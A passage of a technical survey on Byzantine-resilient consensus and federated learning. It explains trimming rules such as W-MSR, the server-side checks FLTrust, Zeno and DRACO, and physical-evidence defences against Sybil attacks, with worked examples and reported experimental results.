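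The agents with the highest values and those with the lowest form two sets, which move closer only if some honest agent uses an honest value from outside its own set. If that agent has 2F + 1 neighbours outside its set, at least one honest value remains even if F of those neighbours are malicious and the agent discards the values of another F. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR therefore succeeds if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F malicious neighbours. The result also holds when attackers send different values to different neighbours.

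Five agents that are all linked to one another pass this test for F = 1, which requires a 3-robust network. Of any two separate sets, the smaller has at most two members, so each of its members has at least three neighbours outside. Suppose two honest agents hold 0, two hold 10, and the fifth agent is malicious. To keep the honest agents from moving, it sends 0 to the first pair and 10 to the second. An agent at 0 then receives 0, 10, 10 and the false 0. It discards one 10 and averages the remaining values with its own 0 to get 2.5. Similarly, an agent at 10 moves to 7.5. The gap between the pairs halves each round if the attacker keeps sending each pair its current value, so the honest agents converge to 5.

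Six honest agents can fail to agree if they form two triangles, with each agent also linked to one counterpart in the other triangle. In this example, the agents in the first triangle hold 0, those in the second hold 10, and F is again 1. Each agent receives its own value from both neighbours in its triangle and a different value from its counterpart. It discards the different value as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value. The network is only 1-robust because each agent has only one neighbour outside its triangle. Adding agents would not help, since two groups of 50 linked in the same way would also never agree, even though every agent would have 50 neighbours.

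The condition is weaker when attackers must send the same value to everybody. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that W-MSR then withstands any F attackers exactly when the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, either every agent in one of the sets has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that set, or at least F + 1 agents across the two sets have that many neighbours outside their own set. A network of four agents that are all linked to each other meets this condition for F = 1, although it is not 3-robust. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) checked the consensus conditions for W-MSR with the proof assistant Coq.

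Robust networks have to be dense. In a (2F + 1)-robust network, every agent has at least 2F + 1 neighbours, and a network of n agents can be at most n/2-robust, rounded up. With 100 agents, the guarantee against attackers who send differing values therefore holds only up to F = 24, even if every agent is linked to every other. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks that reach the maximum with as few links as possible. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that agents need fewer direct connections if they relay messages, although values from several links away may arrive late.

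Checking whether an existing network qualifies is also difficult. The definition covers every pair of separate sets of agents, and for 100 agents there are about 10⁴⁷ such pairs. A team of robots whose links change as they move could hardly check them one by one.

### Finding the attacker with a known model

An older approach tries to identify the misbehaving agents. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2012), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, treat the whole network as a system with known equations:

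x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

The vector x(t) holds all the agents' values in round t, and the matrix A holds the averaging weights. The input u(t) is what the misbehaving agents add, and the matrix B records which agents they are. An honest agent knows A and watches its neighbours' values over several rounds. It then checks whether any starting values could have produced that sequence with u equal to zero. If none could, some agent has deviated, and the honest agent tests which small group of misbehaving agents could have produced the values it saw. The method is message-based because the only evidence about any agent is what the agents sent.

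Whether Byzantine agents can be identified depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. To identify k colluding Byzantine agents, the network must be (2k + 1)-connected. For k agents that fail independently, (k + 1)-connectivity is enough. Both results hold for almost all choices of weights. Collusion requires the higher connectivity because, with only 2k separate routes between two parts of the network, k attackers could occupy half of them, and an observer could not tell which half carried false messages.

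The two triangles are 3-connected, so this method can identify one Byzantine agent in a network where W-MSR stalls even when there are none. But it requires more knowledge and computation. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* objects that such methods typically assume every agent knows the entire network, which is unrealistic in large networks. The number of suspect groups also grows quickly, and a network of 100 agents has 161,700 possible groups of three. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes a trade-off in which W-MSR needs little computation but requires a stronger condition on the network.

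Learning creates a more basic problem for this kind of detection. Each honest agent now adds a gradient step computed from private data, so its neighbours can't predict its next value even if they know all the weights. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove a related impossibility result for agents whose error functions may be any convex functions with bounded slopes. If an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest, an attacker can make it produce any answer the attacker chooses. The attacker follows the algorithm perfectly but pretends to have a different error function, chosen to place the overall optimum at that answer. Its messages are identical to those of an honest agent that really has that function, so no test on the messages can expose it.

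### Agreement without the honest optimum

A resilient algorithm therefore has to give up exact optimality in some cases where nobody attacks. Sundaram and Gharesifard's algorithm uses the usual serverless round of an average followed by a gradient step, but each agent averages only the values left after W-MSR trimming. The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Under the same robustness conditions as before, the honest agents come to agree, and their values end up between the lowest and highest of their individual optima.

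Attackers can still influence the result within that region. In one of the paper's examples, five agents are all linked to one another. Three honest agents have the error function x², whose minimum is at 0, and a fourth honest agent has (x − 9)², whose minimum is at 9. The average of the four functions is smallest at 2.25. The fifth agent is malicious and begins by copying the first three. Those three discard the fourth agent's value as too extreme, and everyone drifts towards 0. When the fourth agent's value is close to theirs, the attacker sends a value above it. The three now discard the attacker's value and use the fourth agent's, so the whole group moves upwards until the attacker goes back to copying the three. The honest agents agree with one another but swing between two values forever.

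The agents can also miss the optimum when no attacker is present. Sundaram and Gharesifard construct a 3-robust network in which a quarter of the agents have their optimum at b and the rest have theirs at 0. Each agent in the larger group has exactly one neighbour in the smaller group, and that neighbour could be malicious. An algorithm that is guaranteed to stay within the honest region must therefore return 0, although the true optimum is b/4.

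In the first part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015), Su and Vaidya show that the result can minimise a weighted sum of the honest agents' error functions. If f of the n agents are malicious, all but f of the honest agents are guaranteed a weight of at least 1/n. With ten agents, two of them malicious, at least six of the eight honest agents have a weight of 0.1 or more, but the other two may have almost no influence on the result.

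Honest agents can find the exact optimum if their functions overlap enough. In the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya study agents whose functions all combine the same few basic functions, so that one agent's information partly duplicates another's. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019) reports that agents can find the honest optimum despite a limited number of attackers if all the honest functions share a minimum. A shared minimum is plausible when every agent measures the same physical quantity, but less so when each trains on its own users' data.

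### Many parameters

So far each agent has held a single number. An agent with many parameters could trim each one separately, but this guarantees only that each parameter stays within the range of the honest values. The resulting vector may not be a weighted average of the honest vectors. Suppose three honest agents hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector (0, 0, 0) is within the honest range for each parameter, but it is not a weighted average of the three vectors, because the entries of any such average sum to 1.

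According to *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), no iterative method can guarantee a true mixture with fewer than (d + 2)·f + 1 agents, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of attackers. With one attacker, that means at least 5 agents for two parameters and 1,000,003 for a million.

Centerpoint methods have this drawback. A centerpoint extends the median to d dimensions. Any half-space that contains it also contains at least 1/(d + 1) of the points. If fewer than that share of the points are malicious, the centerpoint must lie among the honest ones, because otherwise some half-space would contain it and only malicious points. For robots agreeing on a position in the plane, this allows just under a third of the received points to be false. For a neural network with a million parameters, tolerating a single false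 point would require more than a million honest ones. Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, add that a centerpoint method for multirobot learning assumes that all agents have the same optimum.

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) uses coordinate descent, which improves one parameter while holding the others fixed, so it never treats the parameters as one vector. For the current parameter, each agent broadcasts its value, discards the b largest and b smallest values it receives, averages the rest with its own and takes a gradient step. It may repeat this several times before going on to the next parameter. After the last parameter, it starts again from the first.

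The network condition no longer depends on the number of parameters. At least b + 1 agents must still each be able to reach all the others after all the Byzantine agents are removed and each honest agent loses any b of its remaining incoming links. Yang and Bajwa know of no efficient way to check this either.

Trimming one parameter at a time still doesn't ensure that the whole vector is a mixture of the honest agents' vectors. Yang and Bajwa address this by assuming that all honest agents draw their data from the same source. With enough data, the agents' error functions are then nearly identical, so how the trimming weights them matters little. For convex problems, they prove that the model approaches the best possible one as the data grow, at a rate between that of training alone and that of pooling everyone's data. The method is slow for large models, because one pass through a million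 parameters takes at least a million rounds of messages.

Gaucher and colleagues set a more modest goal, which removes the dependence on d. The honest agents need only end a round closer, on average, to the honest mean than they began. Each agent computes how far every neighbour's vector is from its own and shortens the largest differences before adding them up. If b is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest agent has, the agent shortens the 2b largest differences to the length of the smallest among them. The guarantee holds if

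b < μ/4

where μ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a number computed from its links that is small if the network has a bottleneck. No algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind beyond μ/2. For 80 honest agents that are all linked, μ is 80, so the method tolerates up to 19 attackers, or just under a fifth of all agents. For ten honest agents in a ring, μ is only 0.38, and the guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker.

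### Learning in sparse networks

Ballotta and colleagues object to trimming because it needs dense connections and a shared limit on the number of attackers. In FJ-DGD, the method they propose instead, agents discard nothing. Each remains partly anchored to what it can learn alone, an idea from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of how stubborn people form opinions. Each agent keeps three sets of parameters, which it updates with step size α:

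new y = y − α·∇f(y)

new z = (weighted average of own and neighbours' z) − α·∇f(z)

new x = λ·(new y) + (1 − λ)·(new z)

The agent trains y on its own data alone. It trains z by ordinary distributed gradient descent, in which the attackers can interfere, and it uses the mixture x as its model. The stubbornness λ runs from 0, which is full collaboration, to 1, which is training alone. If the errors that attackers inject have a total size of at most τ per round, the models end up within

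(1 − λ)·τ/(1 − ζ)

of the point they would reach without attacks, where ζ is a number below 1 that describes how fast training converges. Setting λ to 0.25 thus cuts the bound on the attackers' effect by a quarter. But a higher λ also moves that attack-free point away from the shared solution and towards each agent's own optimum, and the agents no longer end with a common model.

Ballotta and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 100 agents scattered over a square, each linked to those within a quarter of the square's side length. Agents had about 15 neighbours on average, but those near a corner had only about five, fewer than the minimum of 11 that every agent would need for W-MSR to withstand any ten broadcasting attackers. Ten randomly chosen agents were malicious and added random noise to the parameters they sent. FJ-DGD improved on the accuracy of ordinary distributed gradient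 descent by up to 78 per cent. Moderately stubborn agents also did better than agents training alone, most clearly when each agent's data lacked five of the ten digits. In longer runs, several agents began to overfit their own data, so the researchers had them stop early.

When nobody attacked, ordinary distributed gradient descent was the most accurate, FJ-DGD with λ = 0.5 came second and training alone came last. In a separate test with ten honest agents, raising λ steadily reduced accuracy on everyone's data but improved accuracy on each agent's own data. The evidence of resilience is also limited. The experiments used random noise, a crude attack that partly cancels out, and did not compare FJ-DGD with W-MSR or any other trimming method. The proof assumes convex error functions and attackers who keep their errors small enough to avoid notice.

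*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) keeps the filtering but applies it in networks where each agent regularly replaces its neighbours with randomly chosen ones. This spreads information quickly over few links, but agents learn of possible neighbours from one another, so attackers can flood these exchanges with their own identifiers until they surround an honest agent.

Each GRANITE agent stores every identifier it has ever received and picks neighbours from this list by a random ranking, so repeating an identifier doesn't improve its chances. As the agent receives the identifiers of more honest agents, the attackers' share of the list falls towards their share of the network. The agent estimates this share each round and sets its filter to allow for more attackers among its neighbours than expected. With 20 neighbours and an estimated share of 10 per cent, the expected number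 of attackers is two, but the filter allows for 12, so that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most one in a thousand.

In tests with 300 agents, each with 20 neighbours, and up to 30 per cent attackers, GRANITE performed almost as well in most cases as it would without attackers. The worst-case theory for Gaucher and colleagues' clipping would require more than 180 neighbours per agent, since all 90 attackers might be neighbours of the same agent. With an earlier neighbour-selection method, BASALT, training collapsed at 30 per cent attackers even when agents discarded all but one of the models they received. After 40 rounds with BASALT, 60 per cent of the honest agents could no longer be reached from all the others.

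This comparison suggests that much of GRANITE's benefit comes from choosing neighbours well. At 30 per cent attackers, its formula with the same one-in-a-thousand risk gives a limit of just over 19 out of 20, so the filter can do very little. Belal and colleagues cap the limit at 19 and acknowledge that their probability bound doesn't cover this case. They also assume that agents know the total number of attackers and that nobody can invent extra identities. They leave proving that training converges for future work.

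## Checking updates against data the server controls

Trimming, Krum and W-MSR all judge a node by what other nodes send. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue that the basic flaw in this approach is that the server has no root of trust. Any client could be malicious, so when two groups of updates disagree, the server has no independent reason to believe either. Attackers can exploit this by tailoring false updates to a particular aggregation rule, so that the updates pass as normal while pushing the model as far as possible in the wrong direction.

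FLTrust gives the server a root dataset, on which it trains just as a client trains on its own data. The server then compares the clients' updates with its own, which no client has altered. Root data can be cheap to collect. According to Cao and colleagues, Google asks employees to type with Gboard to produce it, and the operator of a digit recogniser could pay people to label a hundred images.

### How FLTrust weighs an update

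Each round of FLTrust has four steps:

1. The server sends out the current model. Each client i returns its update gᵢ, and the server computes its own update g₀ from the root dataset.
2. The server gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

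In symbols:

trust score TSᵢ = max(0, gᵢ·g₀ / (‖gᵢ‖·‖g₀‖))

global update = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Rescaling stops an attacker from dominating the average with a very large vector. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues think are more likely to come from honest clients. The server uses its own update only as a reference and leaves it out of the average.

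Suppose a model has two parameters, the server's update is (1, 0), and two honest and two malicious clients send these updates:

| Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (3, 4), honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−10, 0), malicious | −1 | 0 | no weight |
| (6, −8), malicious | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The result is (0.68, 0.24). Without the attackers it would be about (0.71, 0.69), and a plain average of all four updates would be (−0.05, −0.85). With FLTrust, the first parameter moves almost as far as it would without the attackers, but the second moves only about a third as far. The false update (6, −8) gets the same trust score as the honest update (3, 4) because they lie at the same angle to the server's update, on opposite sides.

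The global update can never point against the server's update, since every update in the average has a positive cosine with it. The defence against movement perpendicular to it is much weaker. If ten clients sent (6, −8), the result would be (0.62, −0.52), and the second parameter would move the wrong way. This example has only one perpendicular dimension, while a model with a million parameters has 999,999.

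### The guarantee and its gaps

Cao and colleagues prove a bound that applies to any number of malicious clients. They assume that the error function is bowl-shaped, with curvature between μ and L, that clients take one gradient step per round, and that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's distance from the best model after t rounds is at most

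cᵗ · (starting distance) + 12γΔ/(1 − c)

where γ is the step size and

Δ = σ·√(2/m)·√(d·ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

c = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2γL + (a term that shrinks as m grows)

Here m is the number of root examples, d is the number of parameters and σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. If c is below 1, the effect of the starting distance shrinks to zero and an error floor of 12γΔ/(1 − c) remains.

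This floor falls slowly as the root dataset grows, since halving Δ takes four times as many examples. It rises with the square root of the number of parameters. With 100 root examples and a million parameters, Δ is about 190σ, and reducing it to σ would take about 3.6 million root examples. The formula does not include the number of honest clients, so adding more of them does not improve the bound. By contrast, in the analysis of the trimmed mean by Yin and colleagues, the error falls as more honest machines contribute data.

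A more serious problem is that c is never below 1. The proof sets the step size to μ/(2L²), which makes the term 2γL equal to μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the first two terms of c add up to about 1.10, so the bound grows every round. The sum stays above 1 for all other step sizes too.

No proof could cover every possible number of malicious clients, because the defence can fail when all clients are malicious. Suppose they all send updates at almost a right angle to the server's. Their trust scores are close to zero, but dividing by the sum of the scores restores their full weight. The model then takes a full-length step sideways, which moves it slightly further from the minimum if the loss surface is a round bowl. Honest clients make this attack much harder, because the attackers need higher trust scores to outweigh them and can get these only by also pushing the model forwards. The theorem does not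 account for this effect.

Two lemmas from the same proof also give a bound for training on the root data alone. This bound lacks the term 2γL, so it does shrink if the root dataset is large enough, and the factor of 12 in the floor becomes 4. The theoretical guarantee is therefore better if the server ignores its clients, so the case for FLTrust has to rest on experiments. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on 100 root examples misclassified 21 per cent of test images, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust.

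### Six datasets and five attacks

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits (spread either evenly or unevenly among the clients), images of clothing, small photographs, tissue images from cancer patients, and movement data from the phones of 30 people. Each person in the phone data was one client, the tissue images were split among 40 clients, and the other datasets were split among 100. A fifth of the clients were malicious in the main tests, and the root dataset had 100 examples.

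Four of the attacks were untargeted. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels. The other three optimise false updates against particular rules: the Krum attack against Krum, the Trim attack against the trimmed mean and median, and an adaptive attack against FLTrust. The attackers in these three knew every client's data and updates. For each rule, the table gives the percentage of test examples that the model misclassified under the worst of the four attacks.

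| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Krum, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | Median, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 13 | 13 |
| Digits, uneven | 4 | 5 | 6 | 91 | 23 | 90 |
| Clothing | 10 | 11 | 14 | 90 | 34 | 27 |
| Photographs | 16 | 18 | 20 | 90 | 72 | 82 |
| Phone movement | 3 | 4 | 5 | 22 | 36 | 13 |
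| Tissue | 10 | 10 | 13 | 95 | 55 | 47 |

Under attack, FLTrust was never more than four points worse than a plain average without attackers. The other rules did much worse, even though Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of malicious clients.

In the fifth attack, a backdoor, malicious clients trained on images with a hidden pattern and then multiplied their updates by the number of clients. The attack succeeded on at most 3 per cent of the targeted examples under FLTrust and at most 7 per cent under Krum. On the photographs, it succeeded on 96 per cent under both the trimmed mean and the median.

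The claim that FLTrust is secure depends most on the test against the adaptive attack. This attack starts from the false updates of the Trim attack and adjusts them step by step to move FLTrust's result further in the wrong direction. On all six datasets, FLTrust had the same error under both attacks, to the nearest percentage point. Either the Trim attack was already close to the worst possible, or the search was too weak to improve on it. The search took 100 steps for each false update, and each step tried only one random direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

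The FLTrust experiments also varied the share of malicious clients. On the unevenly spread digits, FLTrust withstood the earlier attacks with up to 90 per cent of clients malicious. Krum failed at 10 per cent under the attack designed for it, and the trimmed mean and median had errors above 85 per cent once 40 per cent of clients were malicious. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust's error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack, with up to 40 per cent of clients malicious on the phone data and up to 60 per cent on the clothing and photographs.

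Cao and colleagues removed parts of FLTrust to test what each contributes. On the unevenly spread digits, letting negative cosines count raised the error to 28 per cent without any attack and to at least 90 per cent under every attack. Without rescaling, FLTrust still withstood the untargeted attacks, but the error under the backdoor attack reached 94 per cent. Adding the server's own update to the average, with a trust score of 1, raised the error under the adaptive attack to 94 per cent, even though that update is the only one certain to be honest. They suggest that giving the server's small dataset so much weight leaves less for the honest clients.

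### How large and how representative the root data must be

Increasing the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples made little difference on the unevenly spread digits. A hundred examples were enough to bring the error under attack close to that of a plain average without attackers, and larger sets reduced it only slightly. This is much better than the theorem suggests, but the main tests drew the root examples at random from the same pool as the clients' data. An operator who collects examples independently would rarely match the clients' data so closely.

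Cao and colleagues therefore also drew a growing share of the root examples from a single class. An even split across classes would give that class 10 per cent for the digits, clothing and photographs, 12.5 per cent for the tissue images and 17 per cent for the phone data. The table shows FLTrust's percentage error under the worst untargeted attack.

| Dataset | Fair share | 20% from one class | 40% | 60% | 80% |
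|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 4 | 5 | 8 | 89 | 90 |
| Digits, uneven | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 90 |
| Clothing | 14 | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| Photographs | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |
| Phone movement | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Tissue | 13 | 14 | 14 | 89 | 89 |

Moderate bias in the root examples does little harm, but beyond a certain point the defence fails. With 60 per cent of them from one class, the error on the evenly spread digits was 5 per cent without an attack and 89 per cent with one. The clothing and tissue images show the same pattern. An operator who tested the system without attackers would have seen a slightly less accurate model and no sign that the defence had failed.

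### Zeno: measuring the error an update removes

The server can also use its data to test each update directly. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have it apply the update to a copy of the model and measure the change in error on a few examples of its own:

score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ·‖u‖²

Here x is the current model, u is a worker's gradient, γ is the step size and f is the error on the server's examples. The last term, weighted by a small constant ρ, penalises long updates because they do more damage if they are false. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where b must be at least the number of malicious workers.

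Suppose the model has one parameter with the value 2, the error is x², γ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.001. Two honest workers send 3.6 and 4.4, and three malicious ones all send −4. The honest updates score 1.30 and 1.55, and the malicious ones each score −1.78. With b = 3, the server averages 3.6 and 4.4 to get 4, which is the true gradient. The median of the five updates is −4. Being in the majority doesn't help the attackers, because each update's score is independent of the others.

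Zeno therefore needs only one honest worker. If n workers include f malicious ones and the noise in honest updates has variance V, Xie and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the gradient falls during training towards a limit of at most

2V·(b − f + 1)·(n − f)/(n − b)²

With 20 workers, 8 of them malicious, this limit is 0.17V if the server discards exactly 8 updates and 1.88V if it discards 12. When b equals f, the limit is 2V/(n − f), so adding honest workers improves the guarantee, unlike in FLTrust's theorem.

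The formula doesn't include the number of examples the server uses for scoring, so Xie and colleagues conclude that one would be enough in theory. But their proof treats these examples as independent of the updates in the average, even though the server chose those updates because they scored well on the examples. With a single example, an update that improves predictions for cats and ruins them for everything else could score highly whenever the server draws a cat. The server draws the examples after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to them, but they can still send several such updates and wait for a draw that favours one of them.

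In experiments on small photographs with 20 workers, the server used Zeno to score updates on four images per round. When 8 workers trained on wrong labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. When 12 did, it performed much better than Krum, the median and the plain average. When 12 workers sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule of the four that kept training from diverging. Its scoring also took less computation than Krum's pairwise comparisons, about 84 units of work compared with 190. However, neither attack was designed to evade Zeno's scoring.

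### Zeno++: judging one update at a time

Some systems apply each update as soon as it arrives, so that fast workers needn't wait for slow ones. The server then has no group of updates to compare. Even if it saved the last few, a single malicious worker could have sent them all. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) adapts the scoring method to this case.

Testing every arriving update on a copy of the model would take too long, so the server keeps a gradient v computed from its own validation data and refreshes it from time to time. It rescales each arriving update g to the length of v and accepts it if

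γ·(v·g) − ρ·‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ε is a small tolerance. Because g and v now have the same length, this is equivalent to a minimum cosine:

cosine ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Zeno++ is thus similar to FLTrust, but it accepts or rejects each update instead of giving it a trust score. A large enough ρ also rules out updates nearly perpendicular to the server's, which were the weak point of FLTrust's theorem. Xie and colleagues prove convergence for any number of malicious workers, up to an error that depends on how well the validation data match the training data and how old v is. However, the proof counts only accepted updates, and these may be far apart in time if honest workers are rare.

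In the Zeno++ experiments, the server held 2,500 of the 50,000 training photographs and ten workers shared the rest. Zeno++ made reasonable progress even when eight of the workers sent gradients that were reversed and ten times too long. It did much better than training on the server's photographs alone, so the honest workers were contributing. Kardam, an earlier message-based method for this setting, rejected all the false updates but also nearly 99 per cent of the honest ones, and did worse than training on the server's photographs alone.

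Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates. With the settings used, the minimum cosine for accepting an update was at most 0.02, so about half of the honest updates must have been nearly perpendicular to the server's gradient or pointed against it. Random batches account for some of this, as do delays, since workers could send gradients computed from a model up to 15 updates old. The server can trust the gradient it computes from a small clean dataset, but that gradient is very noisy.

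### Giving several workers the same data

If the server controls all the training data, it can give the same examples to several workers and check whether their gradients match. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this redundancy to recover the exact gradient. To withstand f malicious workers, the server forms groups of 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same examples. At least f + 1 members of each group are honest and return identical gradients, so the server takes the majority gradient from each group and adds these together. The trained model is the same as it would be without attackers, for any error function and however much the data differ between groups.

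No method can achieve this with less redundancy. If only 2f workers had a particular example, f of them could agree on a false gradient. The server would then receive two different answers, each from f workers, and have no way to choose between them.

Each worker must compute 2f + 1 times as much, so with 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, each does 21 times the normal work. A second version of DRACO arranges the examples in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. The worker sends a single weighted combination of its gradients, with weights chosen so that the server can calculate which answers are false. This version needs the same redundancy but doesn't require the workers to divide evenly into groups.

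Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how long each round took when 45 workers, 5 of them malicious, trained a large image model. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Method | Workers' gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68 |
| DRACO, circle | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75 |
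| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 254 |

The workers' computation rose about thirteenfold, close to the elevenfold increase predicted by the theory. But communication still took longer than computation, so the whole round took only a little more than twice as long as with a plain average. DRACO was also faster than the geometric median, although much of that advantage came from the server computing the median slowly. A coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean would have been harder to beat.

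### Less redundancy for an approximate answer

An operator who can accept a small error needs far less redundancy. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) propose a method called LAD in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*. Each of the n nodes stores the whole dataset, divided into n parts. Each round, the server randomly assigns k parts to each node, with overlaps. The node sends the average of its k gradients, and the server combines these averages with an ordinary robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

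The redundancy here makes honest updates more alike, so that false ones have less room to hide. If the gradients of the parts have a spread of at most β², the expected squared distance of an honest update from the overall mean is at most

β²·(n − k)/(k·(n − 1))

With 100 nodes, this is β² for k = 1, about β²/3 for k = 3 and β²/11 for k = 10. The error of a robust rule depends on the spread of the honest updates, so the error shrinks too.

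Li and colleagues calculate that with 100 nodes, 35 of them malicious, and a typical robust rule, three parts per node are enough to lower the error bound below its value without redundancy. DRACO would need 71 parts per node, but would remove the error completely. LAD's bound reaches zero only when every node computes all 100 parts. In tests on a small linear problem with 20 malicious nodes out of 100, LAD improved on the trimmed mean, and the improvement was clearer as k increased. The malicious nodes sent reversed and doubled gradients, so the tests don't show how LAD would perform against an adaptive attack.

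*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to reduce the overhead. The data owner fits a smooth curve through its pieces of data, adding random noise for privacy, and sends each worker a different point on the curve. Each worker applies the required function to its point, and the owner uses the results to approximate the answers for the original pieces. Because the results should be consistent with one another, the owner can isolate workers that sent false ones by comparing reconstructions and testing workers in groups.

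### Why redundancy sits on the border

Redundancy resembles a side-information defence because it relies on information the workers did not supply. The server assigned the data, so it knows which results should be identical. In DRACO, the server could judge a worker differently based on the same set of messages if it had assigned the examples differently.

But the assignment is a setting of the method, not evidence about whether a particular worker is honest. With the assignment fixed, the verdict depends only on the messages, so DRACO is message-based by the test set out earlier. It also shares the main limitation of message-based defences. The server can check whether two answers match but not whether either is correct, so it accepts a false answer if most of a group agree on it. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes this dependence on an honest majority as the critical weakness of coded computing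 in general. For one common code, the honest workers must outnumber the malicious ones by more than (K − 1)·p, where K is the number of pieces of data and p is the degree of the polynomial to be computed. With ten pieces and a degree of 2, the margin must be more than 18 workers.

Redundancy also requires the server to hand out the training data, which rules it out for most federated learning. A hospital can't send its patients' records to several other hospitals so that they can check its gradient. With FLTrust and Zeno, the clients keep their own data and the server needs only a small sample of its own.

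A server with spare computing power could go beyond comparing workers' messages by recomputing some of their batches itself. It could then catch a false answer even if every member of a group had agreed on it, because it would have a correct answer that didn't come from any worker. But the more batches it checked, the more work it would duplicate.

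## Judging nodes by physical evidence

Root datasets and repeated computation both need a party that controls some data. A team of robots may have no such party, but its members can often see one another, and they receive one another's radio signals. In *How Physicality Enables Trust*, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) argue that networks of robots, connected vehicles, drones and sensors should use this physical evidence to decide which nodes to trust.

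### The case for physical evidence

An attacker can choose every number in a message but has much less control over the physical traces it leaves. For example, making a false update look normal can defeat a trimmed mean, but it doesn't change the direction the radio signal comes from.

Most networks today rely on authentication, which checks a device's identity. In their survey, Gil and colleagues argue that this is not enough for machines that act without human supervision, and that trust should also depend on how a device behaves, because a device with a valid identity can still run faulty or hijacked software. Authentication by cryptographic keys is also hard to maintain when devices have little computing power or constantly join and leave.

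The survey also argues for expressing trust as a number. An engineer who knows how reliable the physical evidence is can then calculate how much damage attackers can do before the honest agents stop listening to them. The survey found few theoretical results of this kind, one of which is the algorithm of Yemini and colleagues described below.

### One transmitter posing as many

The best-developed example concerns the Sybil attack, in which one malicious node invents many identities. This seriously threatens message-based defences because it can turn a minority into a majority. If five honest nodes face one transmitter posing as six, the transmitter controls the median. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier proofs that practical distributed networks can't rule out the attack without a central authority.

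One defence measures how much of a client's signal arrives from each direction, called a spatial fingerprint. Suppose a signal reaches the receiver directly from 40 degrees, weakened by an obstacle, and also bounces off a wall and arrives from 60 degrees. The fingerprint then has two peaks, whose heights reflect the strength of each path. If the same transmitter sends messages under ten names, all ten fingerprints have the same two peaks.

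Measuring a signal's direction normally takes a large array of antennas, too bulky for a small robot. A quadrotor can imitate one by spinning on the spot and combining measurements taken at different angles, a technique called synthetic aperture radar. The robot in this design has two antennas 20 centimetres apart and uses the ratio of the signals they receive. An attacker that varies its transmission power to look like several devices changes both signals by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

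From the fingerprints, the receiver computes a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each client:

confidence = honesty × (1 − similarity to client 1) × (1 − similarity to client 2) × …

Honesty measures how well the direction of a client's signal matches the client's reported location. Similarity measures how closely the client's signal fingerprint matches another client's. A client with an honesty of 0.9 and similarities of 0.05 and 0.1 to two others has a confidence of about 0.77. If one of those similarities were 0.98, because the same transmitter was using both names, the client's confidence would be below 0.02.

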